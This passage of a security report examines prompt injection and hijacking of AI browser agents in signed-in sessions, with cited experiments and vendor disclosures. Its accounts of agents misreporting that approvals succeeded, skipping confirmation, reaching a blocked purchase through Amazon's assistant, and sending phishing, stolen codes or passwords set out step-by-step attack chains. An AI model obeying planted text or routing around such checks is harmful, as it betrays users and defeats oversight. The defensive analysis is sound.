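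Someone also has to produce the envelope, which Hossen did in two ways. In one, the test configuration specified the permitted action directly. In the other, a small program extracted it from the user's request, but the program recognised only two fixed forms of request and treated any other as authorising nothing. A tool that interpreted ordinary requests would sometimes block actions the user wanted or permit ones the user didn't want. Vague requests would be a problem even for a tool that made no mistakes. "Complete any pending setup tasks" doesn't include an address, so the service would refuse both legitimate and hostile webhooks until the user repeated the request with the address in it.

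Hossen's version also checked only that the submitted scope matched the one the server had on record. It did not compare the requested scope with the user's task. An outside program chooses the scope it asks for, so in real use the envelope would have to state the scope too.

The service must also receive notice of the agent and a tamper-proof copy of the envelope (see the previous section), but some checks could work without its cooperation. A webhook request contains the full address, so software in the browser, or between the browser and the service, could compare that address with the task. An access approval is harder to check because the details of the pending request are on the server. In the meeting example, WhatsApp's server could compare the recipients with a list containing Ana, Ben and Chloe, but it could not check the subject of an encrypted message.

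The check leaves one way for an attack to succeed, which is through the user. In 49 of the 53 access attacks that the server blocked, the agent's final summary listed approving the request as a next step for the user. In two others, the agent wrongly reported that the approval had gone through. A user who trusts the summary may then click the button personally, and the service would have no reason to block the approval. Hossen recommends that the service send its decision to the user without going through the agent.

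### Carrying data from one site to another

Hossen's agents could visit both sites in the experiment because the framework allowed it. Commercial products differ in this respect. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven of them by hand, using harmless pages on two domains. They checked whether each agent could read other tabs and frames (pages embedded in another page, as advertisements often are). They also told each agent to do what a page instructed, as a crude stand-in for a prompt injection.

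| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages for the user | Typed what the page instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
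| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

In every product, the agent received pages as the signed-in user would see them, though in Atlas's agent mode the user had to switch this on. Atlas in agent mode and Claude in Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. Firefox's agent received the text of the main page only when the user clicked a button to summarise it, which makes it much safer but much less useful for sending messages.

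Roesner and Kohlbrenner completed a data theft on Atlas by embedding one page in another and getting the agent to copy text across the boundary into a form that the attacker controlled. The attack worked whether the attacker controlled the outer page or the embedded one. The embedded case, such as a hostile advertisement that takes text from the page around it, is more realistic because websites with private content usually prevent strangers from embedding them.

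The study shows that Claude in Chrome, Gemini and Comet had the access such a theft requires, but not that anyone could trick them into it. All three refused the researchers' simple instructions, and the researchers did not look for more sophisticated ones. OpenAI declined even the report about Atlas, saying it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Kohlbrenner nevertheless advised even fairly experienced users not to trust these agents with a browser that holds their credentials. That advice rests on the agents' access and on the record of prompt injections elsewhere, since the study did not measure a success rate.

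In June 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how often attackers could get a browser agent to leak private data. In each test, the agent first carried out an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as a message inbox or a bank account. The user then sent it to a second page, for instance on Discord or Reddit, where an attacker had planted text asking for that data. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the agent wrote exactly the requested data into the second page. They ran most tests on imitation websites, so no private data reached a real service.

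The open-source browsers were tested 100 times on each combination of pages. With GPT-5.4 as its model, the browser BrowserOS leaked private messages into a Discord page in 57% of runs, into a Reddit page in 35% and into a Google form in 100%. The form may be the easiest target because the attacker writes the entire page and the agent's legitimate task is to fill in fields. On saved copies of real pages, the same browser and model leaked data in 40% to 98% of runs, depending on the pages, so the high rates were not limited to the imitation pages.

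Wang and colleagues also had another language model improve the planted text over several rounds, using earlier results. This raised the rate for private messages from 35% to 54% on Reddit, but only from 57% to 58% on Discord. Tests with fixed text therefore sometimes underestimate what an attacker could achieve by practising on a copy of the agent.

The researchers had to test the commercial browsers by hand and ran each combination only three times. When the private data came from messages and the second page was on Discord, Comet and Atlas leaked it in 11 of 12 runs. These runs covered Atlas with GPT-5.5 and Comet with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Comet with GPT-5.4 leaked no messages to GitHub or Reddit in six runs. Three runs per combination are too few to rank the products, but the problem did extend to commercial browsers and fairly recent models.

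The researchers observed no leaks when they removed the planted text and let the agent visit the two pages in turn. Without an attacker, leaks occurred only when a page with private data sat in a frame inside another site's page. The user asked the agent to write a summary of the whole page in a text box, and BrowserOS included the private data in every run. The agent arguably did as the user asked, although the browser would have stopped an ordinary script from making the same transfer.

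In all these tests, the agent has just handled the data the attacker wants. An attacker who plants text on a public page usually cannot arrange that, so the rates apply only to users whose agent has just handled such data. A browser that keeps a long history of the agent's work would put more users in that position. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Comet could combine facts from several pages it had visited earlier.

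Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that works without websites' cooperation. It labels each piece of text with the origin it came from and keeps track of the labels when the agent summarises or combines material. If the agent is about to write text from one origin into a page on another, SOPGuard stops it and prompts the user for approval. Leaks in BrowserOS fell to zero, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer. The result depends on users refusing transfers they did not intend. SOPGuard would also interrupt transfers the user wanted, such as copying a meeting time from Gmail to WhatsApp. Only part of the defence is a hard limit, because it relies on the model to work out which sources a new piece of text derives from.

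### Posting and messaging as the user

Shapira and colleagues examined how an attacker could use a website comment to hijack a session for purposes other than stealing data. In 2025 they built a travel site with a comment section, placed hostile text or images there, and asked four agents to summarise or analyse the page. They presented the hostile text as advice that would help with the task, such as a notice that the page was out of date and a better version existed elsewhere.

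Do Browser, an extension that works in the user's own browser, posted a message on a Twitter test account in which the user appeared to confess to stealing money. In other demonstrations, it joined the attacker's video meeting with the camera and microphone on, and sent a saved Facebook password to the attacker's server. The Twitter demonstration closely resembles the case of an agent that sends messages from a personal account. The agent had a working login, the user had asked for something unrelated, and readers would have had no sign that someone else wrote the post.

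OpenAI's Operator, which ran on a remote machine and normally asked before submitting anything, was harder to misuse. It posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name after the user asked it to complete the whole job while they were away from the computer. Without such a request, the researchers found it much harder to make Operator skip confirmation. The wording of a user's request can therefore weaken a safeguard, and people who delegate messages are likely to want an agent that works unattended.

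Shapira and colleagues ran Browser Use with models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and tried each attack 20 times on each model. Attacks that posted on social media or stole files succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials. For the more complex attacks, the researchers sometimes rephrased the planted text to suit the model. The success rates therefore reflect an attacker who has prepared for a particular model, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

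More recent tests delivered attacks through messages. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) connected OpenClaw to test accounts on WhatsApp, Slack, Telegram and Gmail, along with a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small sum. They prepared 169 attacks with goals such as sending out a summary of the inbox, weakening security settings or transferring money. In May 2026 they reported overall attack success rates from 10.7% to 29.6% for five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

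Success rates varied widely between channels, which the average does not show. In the group-chat attacks, a participant whom the owner had not verified mentioned the agent and asked it directly to do something harmful. All 15 of these attacks, one for each of the five goals on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, succeeded against every model. The most resistant model's 10.7% rate corresponds to 18 successes out of 169 attacks, and 15 of those successes came from group chats. The model resisted nearly all the attacks hidden in emails, documents and web pages.

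The two studies used different agents, attacks and goals, so the fall from 80–100% to these lower figures should not be read as a year's progress. The group-chat result is also specific to how the researchers set up OpenClaw, and each attack ran in a channel that treats a message mentioning the agent as a possible request. The messages arrived through OpenClaw's own chat connections, so the result does not compare browser sessions with API credentials. It is still relevant to anyone who lets an agent answer messages, whatever the connection. In the meeting example, the agent should accept a new time from Ana as information about Ana's plans, but not an instruction from Ana to forward the user's payslip. The models in this study did not reliably make that distinction in group chats.

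An agent can also be wrong about who wrote a message. In *LivePI*, the attackers used their own identities in the chats. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes messages whose text imitates the format in which software presents messages to the model, so the model mistakes part of one message for a separate message from someone else. In July 2026 the study reported that ChatGPT and Claude, connected to email, could attribute an attacker's text to a third person, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, attributed an attacker's Slack message to the channel's administrator. These agents used official connections, so a narrower credential would not have corrected the mistake. A rule that the agent may act only on messages from approved senders would not help either if the model decides who the sender is. The software would have to take the sender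 from the service's own record and enforce the rule outside the model.

No study described here tested the models released in the autumn of 2026, so how often these attacks succeed against them is unknown.

### When a web page takes over its own process

Unlike the attacks described so far, the one in *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) does not depend on persuading a model. Browsers such as Chrome run pages from different sites in separate processes, a protection known as site isolation. An attacker who exploits a memory bug can take over the process that displays the attacker's own page, but normally needs a second bug to reach the user's Gmail. An agent can make the second bug unnecessary because it already has permission to work on both sites.

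In the typical design, the user types a task into a panel, which passes it to a background process. This process sends the task to the model and carries out the resulting actions. It also exchanges messages with a small script in each web page so that the agent can read the page. Lee and colleagues found that the background process did not check which component had sent a task. An attacker who had taken over a page's process could therefore submit a task as though the user had typed it.

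This defeats defences against prompt injection, since the model receives the attacker's task in the place where it expects the user's. In one demonstration, the user had signed in to Gmail and used Nanobrowser, an agent extension for Chrome. When Nanobrowser opened the attacker's page, the attack proceeded as follows:

1. The page exploited the browser bug and read the user's earlier conversations with the agent from the extension's storage.
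2. It submitted a task to write a phishing email based on those conversations.
3. The agent opened Gmail, filled in the recipient, subject and text, and clicked Send.

The user in this example had been looking for job candidates, so the email was about recruitment. Because it came from the user's real account and fitted what the user had been doing, the recipient would struggle to recognise it as fraudulent.

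Lee and colleagues tested two open-source browsers and seven extensions, and eight of the nine accepted forged tasks. The exception, WebPilot, could do little more than summarise pages. Only three, Nanobrowser, Eko and BrowserOS, let the attacker click and type freely on other sites, which an attacker would need to do to send a message. All nine exposed some stored information, such as a name, a conversation history or the API key that the agent used to pay for its model.

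The experiment used an older version of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with two known bugs. Users with an up-to-date browser would be exposed only to unfixed bugs. By the researchers' count, flaws that let an attacker run code in a page's process were reported in Chrome at least once every two months on average from 2023 to 2025, but exploiting one takes far more skill than writing a comment. The researchers did not test closed commercial products such as Atlas or Comet, so the study does not show whether they had the same weakness.

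For comparison, Lee and colleagues also tested ordinary planted text. It made BrowserOS open an address the attacker chose in 89% of trials and Nanobrowser in 52%, but it failed when the attacker's goal required several actions. Hossen's agents did follow a link and then approve a request, so this limit does not hold for every agent or every text. Still, Lee's result suggests that a planted comment would have been less likely than a forged task to produce the Gmail attack.

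A simple fix for forged tasks is to have the background process accept tasks only from the panel. This works because the browser records which component sent each message, and a page cannot alter that record even after an attacker has taken over the page's process. BrowserOS fixed the problems that the researchers had reported and moved to a new design in which tasks reach the agent through a small server on the user's computer. Lee and colleagues confirmed that an attacker's web page could send forged tasks to that server as well, this time without exploiting a memory bug.

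## Attacks shown on released products

Most of the laboratory measurements come from imitation websites or open-source agents. Since 2025, security companies have also attacked commercial browser agents on the real WhatsApp, Gmail, Slack and Amazon. They usually publish a written account, often with a video of a successful attack.

One such run is enough to show that the tested version of the product could do the harmful thing. It doesn't give a success rate, because researchers choose which attacks to publish and rarely report how many attempts failed. Most of these researchers also have something to sell. Zenity, the company behind the best-known cases, sells security for AI agents. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that Zenity announced $125 million in new funding the week it presented its findings. Zenity's overview of the same research,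 *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration.

These interests are a good reason to distrust general statements about how dangerous browser agents are, but a weaker reason to doubt a recorded attack, especially where the product's maker acknowledged the report or changed the product. The University of Washington study by Roesner and Kohlbrenner also found that several of the same products give their agents the access these attacks need.

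In some demonstrations, the agent misuses the user's accounts from inside the browser, and the attacker can do nothing more once the agent stops. In others, the attacker obtains something they can use from another machine even after the agent stops, such as a sign-in code, a password or shared access to the user's files.

### A newsletter request that led to WhatsApp messages

*Grand Theft Atlas*, by Zenity's research group Zenity Labs, describes how the group made OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser send phishing messages to all of a user's WhatsApp contacts. The group reported the attack to OpenAI on January 11, 2026, and Zenity made it public at the Black Hat security conference that August. The researchers chose Atlas because it was the best-protected agentic browser they had tested. Its agent had no access to the computer's files or to services running on the computer, and OpenAI had added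 several checks on what the agent read and did.

The researchers first planted a comment under a post on X. The attack then proceeded as follows:

1. The user asks Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread.
2. The agent reads the comment and follows it to a website that the researchers control.
3. The website presents some additional tasks as part of the sign-up.
4. The agent opens WhatsApp Web, where the user is already signed in, reads the contact list and sends a message to every contact.

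Zenity Labs calls this "intent collision" because the agent combines the user's request and the attacker's instructions into one plan. It also calls the attack "zero-click" because the user does nothing after making the request. But the user must be running Atlas with WhatsApp signed in, and must give Atlas a task that leads it to the planted comment. An attacker can comment under popular posts without knowing which users meet these conditions, but the demonstration doesn't measure how many would.

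Ana, Ben and Chloe would have received the phishing message from a colleague's real account. WhatsApp would have received it from a device the user had linked, as it would have the message about Thursday's meeting. Malware that sends messages through WhatsApp Web has a similar effect, but it must first infect the victim's computer.

OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, includes an AI-generated explanation that classes the WhatsApp messages from the demonstration as realised harm to users, but also calls the attack a proof of concept. Anyone who counts incidents from such a database could therefore count a security company's test as a crime.

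### Judgements that gave way and a limit that held

Zenity Labs encountered four defences on the way to WhatsApp and a fifth on Amazon.

| Defence in Atlas | Question it had to settle | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page check | Does this page look malicious? | Classifier | Gave way |
| Prompt-injection filter | Does this text look like an injected instruction? | Classifier | Gave way |
| Sensitive-site check | Does the user want the agent to act on this site? | Classifier | Gave way |
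| Confirmation before sending | Has the user agreed to this message? | Instruction to the model | Gave way |
| Block on Amazon's final purchase button | None, since the agent may never click it | Code | Held, but the order went through another way |

The first four were judgements, and they stopped some attempts. Atlas recognised the researchers' first, crude website as hostile and refused to continue. When the agent first reached WhatsApp Web, it halted without explanation, and the researchers initially took this for a fixed block on the site. They revised their material until each judgement allowed the attack to proceed. A real attacker could do the same, because anyone could install Atlas and practise on it in private.

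Users probably rely most on the confirmation. OpenAI had put the rule requiring it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The agent therefore skipped the confirmation if the model inferred that the user had already agreed, and the researchers' text led it to infer this. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the wording of the user's own request had weakened a similar safeguard in OpenAI's Operator. A dialog that the browser itself displays, and that only the user can answer, would not depend on the model's inference.

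The sensitive-site check also failed. The classifier had labelled WhatsApp as sensitive, and Atlas still showed that label while the agent sent the messages, but the label no longer restricted what the agent could do.

The Amazon attack began with a similar comment and request. The agent readily put goods in the cart and changed the delivery address to the researchers' own, but stopped at the final purchase button. The researchers tried for a couple of days to get it to click the button but failed. OpenAI had enforced this limit in code, so no text could override it.

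The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. Rufus can buy what is in a customer's cart, and the request came from the customer's signed-in session, so it complied. (Rufus also announced that an Xbox would arrive on Monday, although the order was for a tablet.)

The limit worked as written, but it covered only a button, not the purchase. Rufus was a second confused deputy, with authority to spend the customer's money and no way to detect that someone else had chosen the goods and the address. OpenAI would find it hard to block every route to a purchase on every website, particularly as more sites add assistants. Amazon could more easily block such purchases on its own site because all its orders reach its servers, where a check like Hossen's would run. A block on WhatsApp Web's Send button would have the same weakness as the block on Amazon's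 button, because the agent in the meeting example pressed Enter instead.

### OpenAI's automated attacker and the resignation letter

OpenAI had already published a similar attack on its own browser in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 22, 2025). The attacker sends the user an email with hidden instructions. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply.

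A language model devised this attack. OpenAI had trained the model by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries many approaches and learns from the ones that succeed. While preparing an attack, the model works in a loop:

1. It proposes a text to plant.
2. A simulator runs the target agent as though the agent had come across that text.
3. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
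4. The attacking model uses the record to revise the text, and repeats the process several times before submitting a final version.

The record is more useful than a simple pass or fail because it shows the attacking model where in the agent's reasoning an attempt went wrong. OpenAI does not disclose these reasoning records to outside users, which gives its attacker an advantage over criminals. Reinforcement learning also suits goals that require many steps, where success or failure becomes clear only at the end. OpenAI reported that its attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, using strategies that neither the company's human testers nor outside reports had found. The planted text that Lee and colleagues tested on two open-source browser agents had failed whenever the goal required several actions, but that may have been due more to their text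 than to a lasting limit on such attacks.

OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent's model against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that the updated agent detected the hidden instructions in the email and warned the user. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks.

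The resignation case is valuable evidence because OpenAI had no commercial reason to make Atlas look unsafe, although the post also advertised its testing programme. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It also said that Atlas's agent was designed to ask for confirmation before sending an email, but did not explain why this had not prevented the resignation letter from being sent.

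OpenAI advised users to give the agent specific tasks instead of telling it to review their email and take whatever action is needed. It acknowledged that this does not eliminate the risk, and the newsletter and out-of-office requests were both quite specific. OpenAI's other main suggestion was to keep the agent logged out, or logged in only to the sites needed for the task. That would have prevented the WhatsApp attack, because signing up for a newsletter does not require WhatsApp, but not the resignation letter, because the agent needed the mailbox to carry out the user's request.

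### The response to Zenity and the end of Atlas

Zenity Labs reported its attacks twenty days after OpenAI's post about the update. The researchers may have developed them on the earlier version, so the attacks do not prove that the update failed. On February 17, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged "meaningful risks associated with prompt injection in agentic environments" and told the researchers that it was still working to resist such attacks.

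Zenity Labs stated in August that there was no patch, because an agentic browser is meant to read content and act on it. According to the Russian-language news report *Доверили ИИ-агенту ежедневную рутину?* (Antipov, 2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had strengthened Atlas after the disclosure and applied the same measures to the browser features of the ChatGPT app. Both statements can be true, because a better-trained model or a stricter classifier can stop a particular attack without removing the underlying weakness. Neither account includes a retest, so the effect of the hardening on the WhatsApp attack is unknown.

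OpenAI's notice to users, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, set August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working, a few days after the Black Hat presentation. OpenAI did not give security findings as a reason. It had planned the announcement for July 9, before the presentation, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) presented the closure as part of a consolidation of OpenAI's products.

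Closing Atlas ended the attack on that product, but OpenAI moved the agent's functions to a ChatGPT desktop app, whose browser supports multiple tabs and account logins, and to a Chrome extension. An agent there could still read strangers' text in one tab while logged in to an account in another, though the demonstration does not show whether the same attack would succeed. OpenAI also warned departing users to treat exported cookie or session files as sensitive data.

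### Sign-in codes taken from a mailbox

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes how the researchers used codes and links emailed to a user to take over the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

The researchers sent the user a friendly-looking invitation to coffee with instructions hidden in the email. The user did not have to open it. When asked to summarise the latest emails, Claude read the instructions and used its JavaScript tool to run the researchers' script in the browser. Claude refused scripts that looked harmful, but the researchers concealed what theirs did. Once the script was running, the theft no longer depended on Claude's judgement. The script used the Gmail session as any script on Gmail's own page could, and the browser attached the user's cookies to its requests.

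For Slack, the attack continued as follows:

1. The script sends the user's email address to the attacker's server.
2. On the attacker's side, a second copy of Claude in Chrome enters that address on Slack's sign-in page.
3. Slack emails a confirmation code to the user.
4. The script finds the code in Gmail and forwards it to the attacker.
5. The attacker enters the code and receives a separate Slack session, with the user's message history and identity.

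The researchers used X's password-reset procedure in a similar way. On Claude.ai, they intercepted an emailed sign-in link and obtained the user's past chats, uploaded files and connectors. Connectors are Claude's official integrations with services such as Google Drive, Gmail and Calendar. An intruder with that session can use them without stealing an API credential for any of the services.

The session formula given earlier counts only the sites in S, where the browser is already signed in. If S includes a mailbox m, let R(m) be the set of sites that let someone sign in with nothing more than a code or link sent to m. The attacker's reach then becomes

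Reach = ⋃ A(s), for every site s in S ∪ R(m).

A site that also requires a code from an app on the user's phone is not in R(m). Replacing the Gmail session with an API credential does not necessarily remove the extra sites from R(m). A credential with `gmail.readonly` still lets an agent read codes sent by email, though the attacker would need a way to get them out. A credential with only `gmail.send` does not expose those codes.

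The researchers also used the script to steal emails and to make the attacker an editor of every file in the user's Google Drive. Changing the password, ending every session and resetting two-factor authentication would not remove the attacker's access to Drive. The user would have to find and remove the sharing.

The script tool worked even in Claude in Chrome's mode where the agent asks before acting, because the tool did not require approval for the site concerned. In the Drive attack, however, the user had to approve a reasonable-looking plan that included Google Drive. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* calls the whole chain zero-click, which is not quite accurate given that approval.

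Zenity Labs sent its first report to Anthropic on December 27, 2025, through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports. A month later the report received the status "Informative", which HackerOne uses for reports that are useful but do not call for a fix. HackerOne closed a second report, about the account takeovers, as a duplicate. On January 27, 2026, Anthropic told the researchers that this report was ineligible for its vulnerability disclosure programme.

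The classification reflects whether Anthropic considered the behaviour a reportable defect, and is not a denial that the attack worked. CTech reported that some of the companies Zenity contacted issued fixes while others argued that the behaviour was intended, but did not specify which. Zenity Labs said the vulnerabilities were still present when it published its account.

### Comet's one-time codes and the password vault

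An attacker can steal emailed login codes without running a script. *Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, 2025) had already shown this on Perplexity's browser Comet, using only a hidden instruction in a Reddit comment. When the user clicked a button to summarise the page, the agent looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, started a new login, and read the resulting one-time code in Gmail. It then posted the address and code as a reply to the comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

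Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent. They reported the attack on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity introduced a first fix two days later. A retest on July 28 showed the fix was incomplete. On August 13 the attack appeared to be blocked. After publishing their account on August 20, however, the researchers found that Perplexity still had not fully prevented attacks of this kind.

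Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a more serious attack on Comet, which the group reported on November 3, 2025. The user had installed the extension of 1Password, a password manager that had a partnership with Perplexity. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions below the ordinary meeting details. When the user asked Comet to deal with the invitation, the agent opened 1Password's website, displayed a stored password, and sent it with the username to the researchers' server. It then told the user it had completed the task.

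1Password requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a long value generated on the user's device, to sign in on a new device. This protects against an intruder who has stolen only the password, but Comet was working in a browser where the user had already signed in with both. In the researchers' set-up, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and signed in to the 1Password website automatically.

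Having 1Password fill in the login, as in its arrangement with Anthropic, does not protect a password if the agent can also open the vault as a web page and display its contents.

In a second version of the attack, the agent changed the 1Password account's password to one the attacker had chosen, and sent the attacker the account's email address and Secret Key. Multi-factor authentication would have stopped the attacker from completing this takeover. It would not have prevented the first attack, because the agent copied the stored password from a vault that was already open.

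1Password concluded that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product, but it published an advisory in January 2026 and added settings that let users turn off automatic sign-in to the website and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. In February, Perplexity improved its detection of injected text, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent on sites they choose. That block is a hard limit, and according to Zenity Labs it would have prevented the whole attack if the user had applied it to 1Password. The strongest of these protections were off by default when Zenity published its account, so they helped only people who already knew about the risk.

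Hard limits can also have gaps. In earlier tests, Comet's agent opened files on the user's computer, and Perplexity then blocked this in code. Zenity reports that it got around the block twice, each time getting the agent to reach the files, because each fix covered only the route Zenity had disclosed. In the Amazon failure, by contrast, Atlas's agent never clicked the forbidden button.

### Six products, one puzzle

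LayerX, another company that sells browser security, tried the same attack on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude extension, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, the agent solved a puzzle rigged by the researchers, then received an instruction to open another page and copy some text. That page led to a private repository on GitHub, where the user was signed in, and the agent extracted credentials for SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers.

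None of the six agents identified this as a violation of its rules. They treated the theft as the next step of the game. The researchers had used a harmless text file instead of a working credential. A real SSH key could have let the attacker log in to a company's servers without the browser.

The same attack worked on products from six companies, so a mistake in one company's code is unlikely to explain it. The test can't be used to rank the products, because the only reported result is that all six failed. The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* describes how the companies responded after LayerX contacted them between October 2025 and January 2026. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the flaw in Atlas, Anthropic attempted a fix that was ineffective, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not reply.

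Zenity's PleaseFix collection covers Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Edge with Copilot. Antipov puts the total at about twenty problems and reports that Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said Atlas had the most safeguards of the products tested. In some of these attacks, the agent reached developer tools running on the user's computer. This let the attacker run commands on the machine through Comet and Gemini, while on Edge the agent damaged a database.

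Other attacks in the collection planted false entries in the browser's history, which the agent later treated as facts about the user. Atlas then added the attacker to a private GitHub repository, and Gemini deleted servers in the user's Amazon cloud account. This technique requires a click by the user or the agent. The planted entries remain until the user clears the history, so the harm can come later than the attack, and watching the agent closely during one suspicious task would not be enough to prevent it.

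### Malicious extensions

An attacker can also control an agent through another extension in the same browser. The user must first install the malicious extension, which is harder to bring about than getting a planted comment read. But the user may get little warning from Chrome's permissions. An extension normally needs permission to read websites, so one that requests no permissions looks harmless.

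LayerX found that a malicious browser extension could direct Claude in Chrome, a flaw it named ClaudeBleed. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*, the extension gives instructions to Claude rather than reading Gmail or Google Drive itself. Claude already has access through the user's session and can send emails, share documents or copy code from GitHub. LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, 2026, and on May 6 Anthropic released a version intended to address it, which accepted only a set of pre-approved tasks from the page.

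Researchers at Manifold Security then found a weakness in that fix. According to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026), a pre-approved task starts with a click, but Claude in Chrome did not check where the click came from, so another extension could simulate it and make Claude act without the user's approval. An attacker could use this to read the victim's Gmail messages, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold reported the problem on May 21. In July it said the attack still worked in all eight versions released since the report.

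Lee and colleagues had found a similar mistake in open-source agents, whose background process did not check which component had sent a task. Their attack required a bug in the browser, while Manifold's required an installed extension. In both cases the software treated a message or a click as the user's without checking its source. Unlike prompt injection, this mistake has a conventional fix. Browsers mark whether a click came from the user's input or from a script, and an extension can check that mark before it starts a task.

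An agent can still be shown an altered page even when its clicks are checked. CyberScoop reported that researchers removed the labels around passwords and other sensitive information in Claude's interface, then prompted Claude to send files to an outside server. An attacker could also tell the model to delete emails that would reveal what it had done. Ax Sharma, Manifold's head of research, considered the altered interface more sophisticated than the injected instruction because it made the agent's actions look legitimate "from the inside". Monitoring the text of prompts would therefore miss part of such an attack, though Manifold has a commercial interest in other kinds of monitoring.

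## Crime and accidents recorded in real use

In Zenity's demonstration, an AI agent sent phishing messages to every contact in a user's WhatsApp account. Criminals in Brazil have done the same since 2025 with malware that contains no language model. It finds a browser in which the victim has signed in to WhatsApp Web and operates it with ordinary automation tools. Security companies have documented these campaigns well. The campaigns are the best evidence of what an attacker does with an open session, but poor evidence of how often anyone hijacks an agent.

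### A worm that needs a logged-in browser

SORVEPOTEL is a worm, a program that spreads by sending copies of itself. According to Trend Micro's *Self-Propagating Malware Spreading Via WhatsApp, Targets Brazilian Users* (2025), victims received a ZIP archive on WhatsApp from a friend or colleague, and a note in Portuguese asking them to open it on a PC. The archive contained a disguised shortcut that downloaded the rest of the malware. The attack depended on the victim making a mistake, but the file came from someone they knew.

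One part of the malware watched for visits to Brazilian banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and could cover their pages with fake forms to collect passwords. The other part dealt with WhatsApp:

1. It looked for WhatsApp's data in the browser and stopped if it found none, so it ran only where the victim had logged in.
2. It installed Selenium, a legitimate tool that developers use to control a browser when they test websites.
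3. It used Selenium to load a script into WhatsApp Web, and the script called the page's own functions for sending messages and files.
4. It sent the ZIP archive to all the victim's contacts and groups.

The SORVEPOTEL malware called a function to send each message, and WhatsApp's own code encrypted the message and sent it from a device that the user had linked. The malware did not need a password, a sign-in code or a copy of the encryption keys. A browser agent presses Enter instead of calling a function, but WhatsApp's code still encrypts the message and sends it from a linked device.

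WhatsApp banned many of the infected accounts for sending spam. This suggests that WhatsApp can detect automation when the volume is high enough, but by then many of the messages have gone out, and the victim loses the account. Three messages about a meeting or a single fraudulent request to the victim's employer would hardly stand out.

Trend Micro had detected 477 cases when it published its report, 457 of them in Brazil. The cases are concentrated there because the attackers targeted Brazil, with malware that checked the computer's language and region before continuing. The total covers only computers that Trend Micro monitors.

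In *WhatsApp Worm Targets Brazilian Banking Customers*, the security company Sophos reports finding the first stage of the infection on more than 1,000 computers at over 400 customers, but Selenium in only five infections. Sophos thought it likely that the worm had hijacked WhatsApp sessions in those five. The attackers' servers delivered the later parts only to machines that passed certain checks, so the other infections were not all failed hijackings. Still, the count of infected computers greatly overstates the number of WhatsApp accounts that Sophos had reason to think the worm had used.

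### Copied profiles and later campaigns

On October 8, 2025, Trend Micro noticed a new version of the malware used in a campaign it calls Water Saci. *Active Water Saci Campaign Spreading Via WhatsApp Features Multi-Vector Persistence* describes how this version closed Chrome, copied the victim's browser profile to another folder, and restarted Chrome from the copy. The copy included the cookies, login tokens and saved session, so WhatsApp Web opened already logged in, without asking for a QR code.

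Said, Morio and colleagues had found that even WhatsApp Web's own code cannot extract the private identity key from the browser. That protection did not help here, because the malware copied all of the browser's stored data and let a browser use it, without extracting the key. A separate profile for an agent is also a folder on the computer, so malware written to look for it could copy it in the same way.

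The new version also let its operators pause and resume the campaign on many computers at once, because the malware checked with a server before writing to each contact. It also sent the operators the victim's contact list and a record of which contacts it had reached. Each contact received a greeting that used their name and matched the time of day, then the file, then a closing line.

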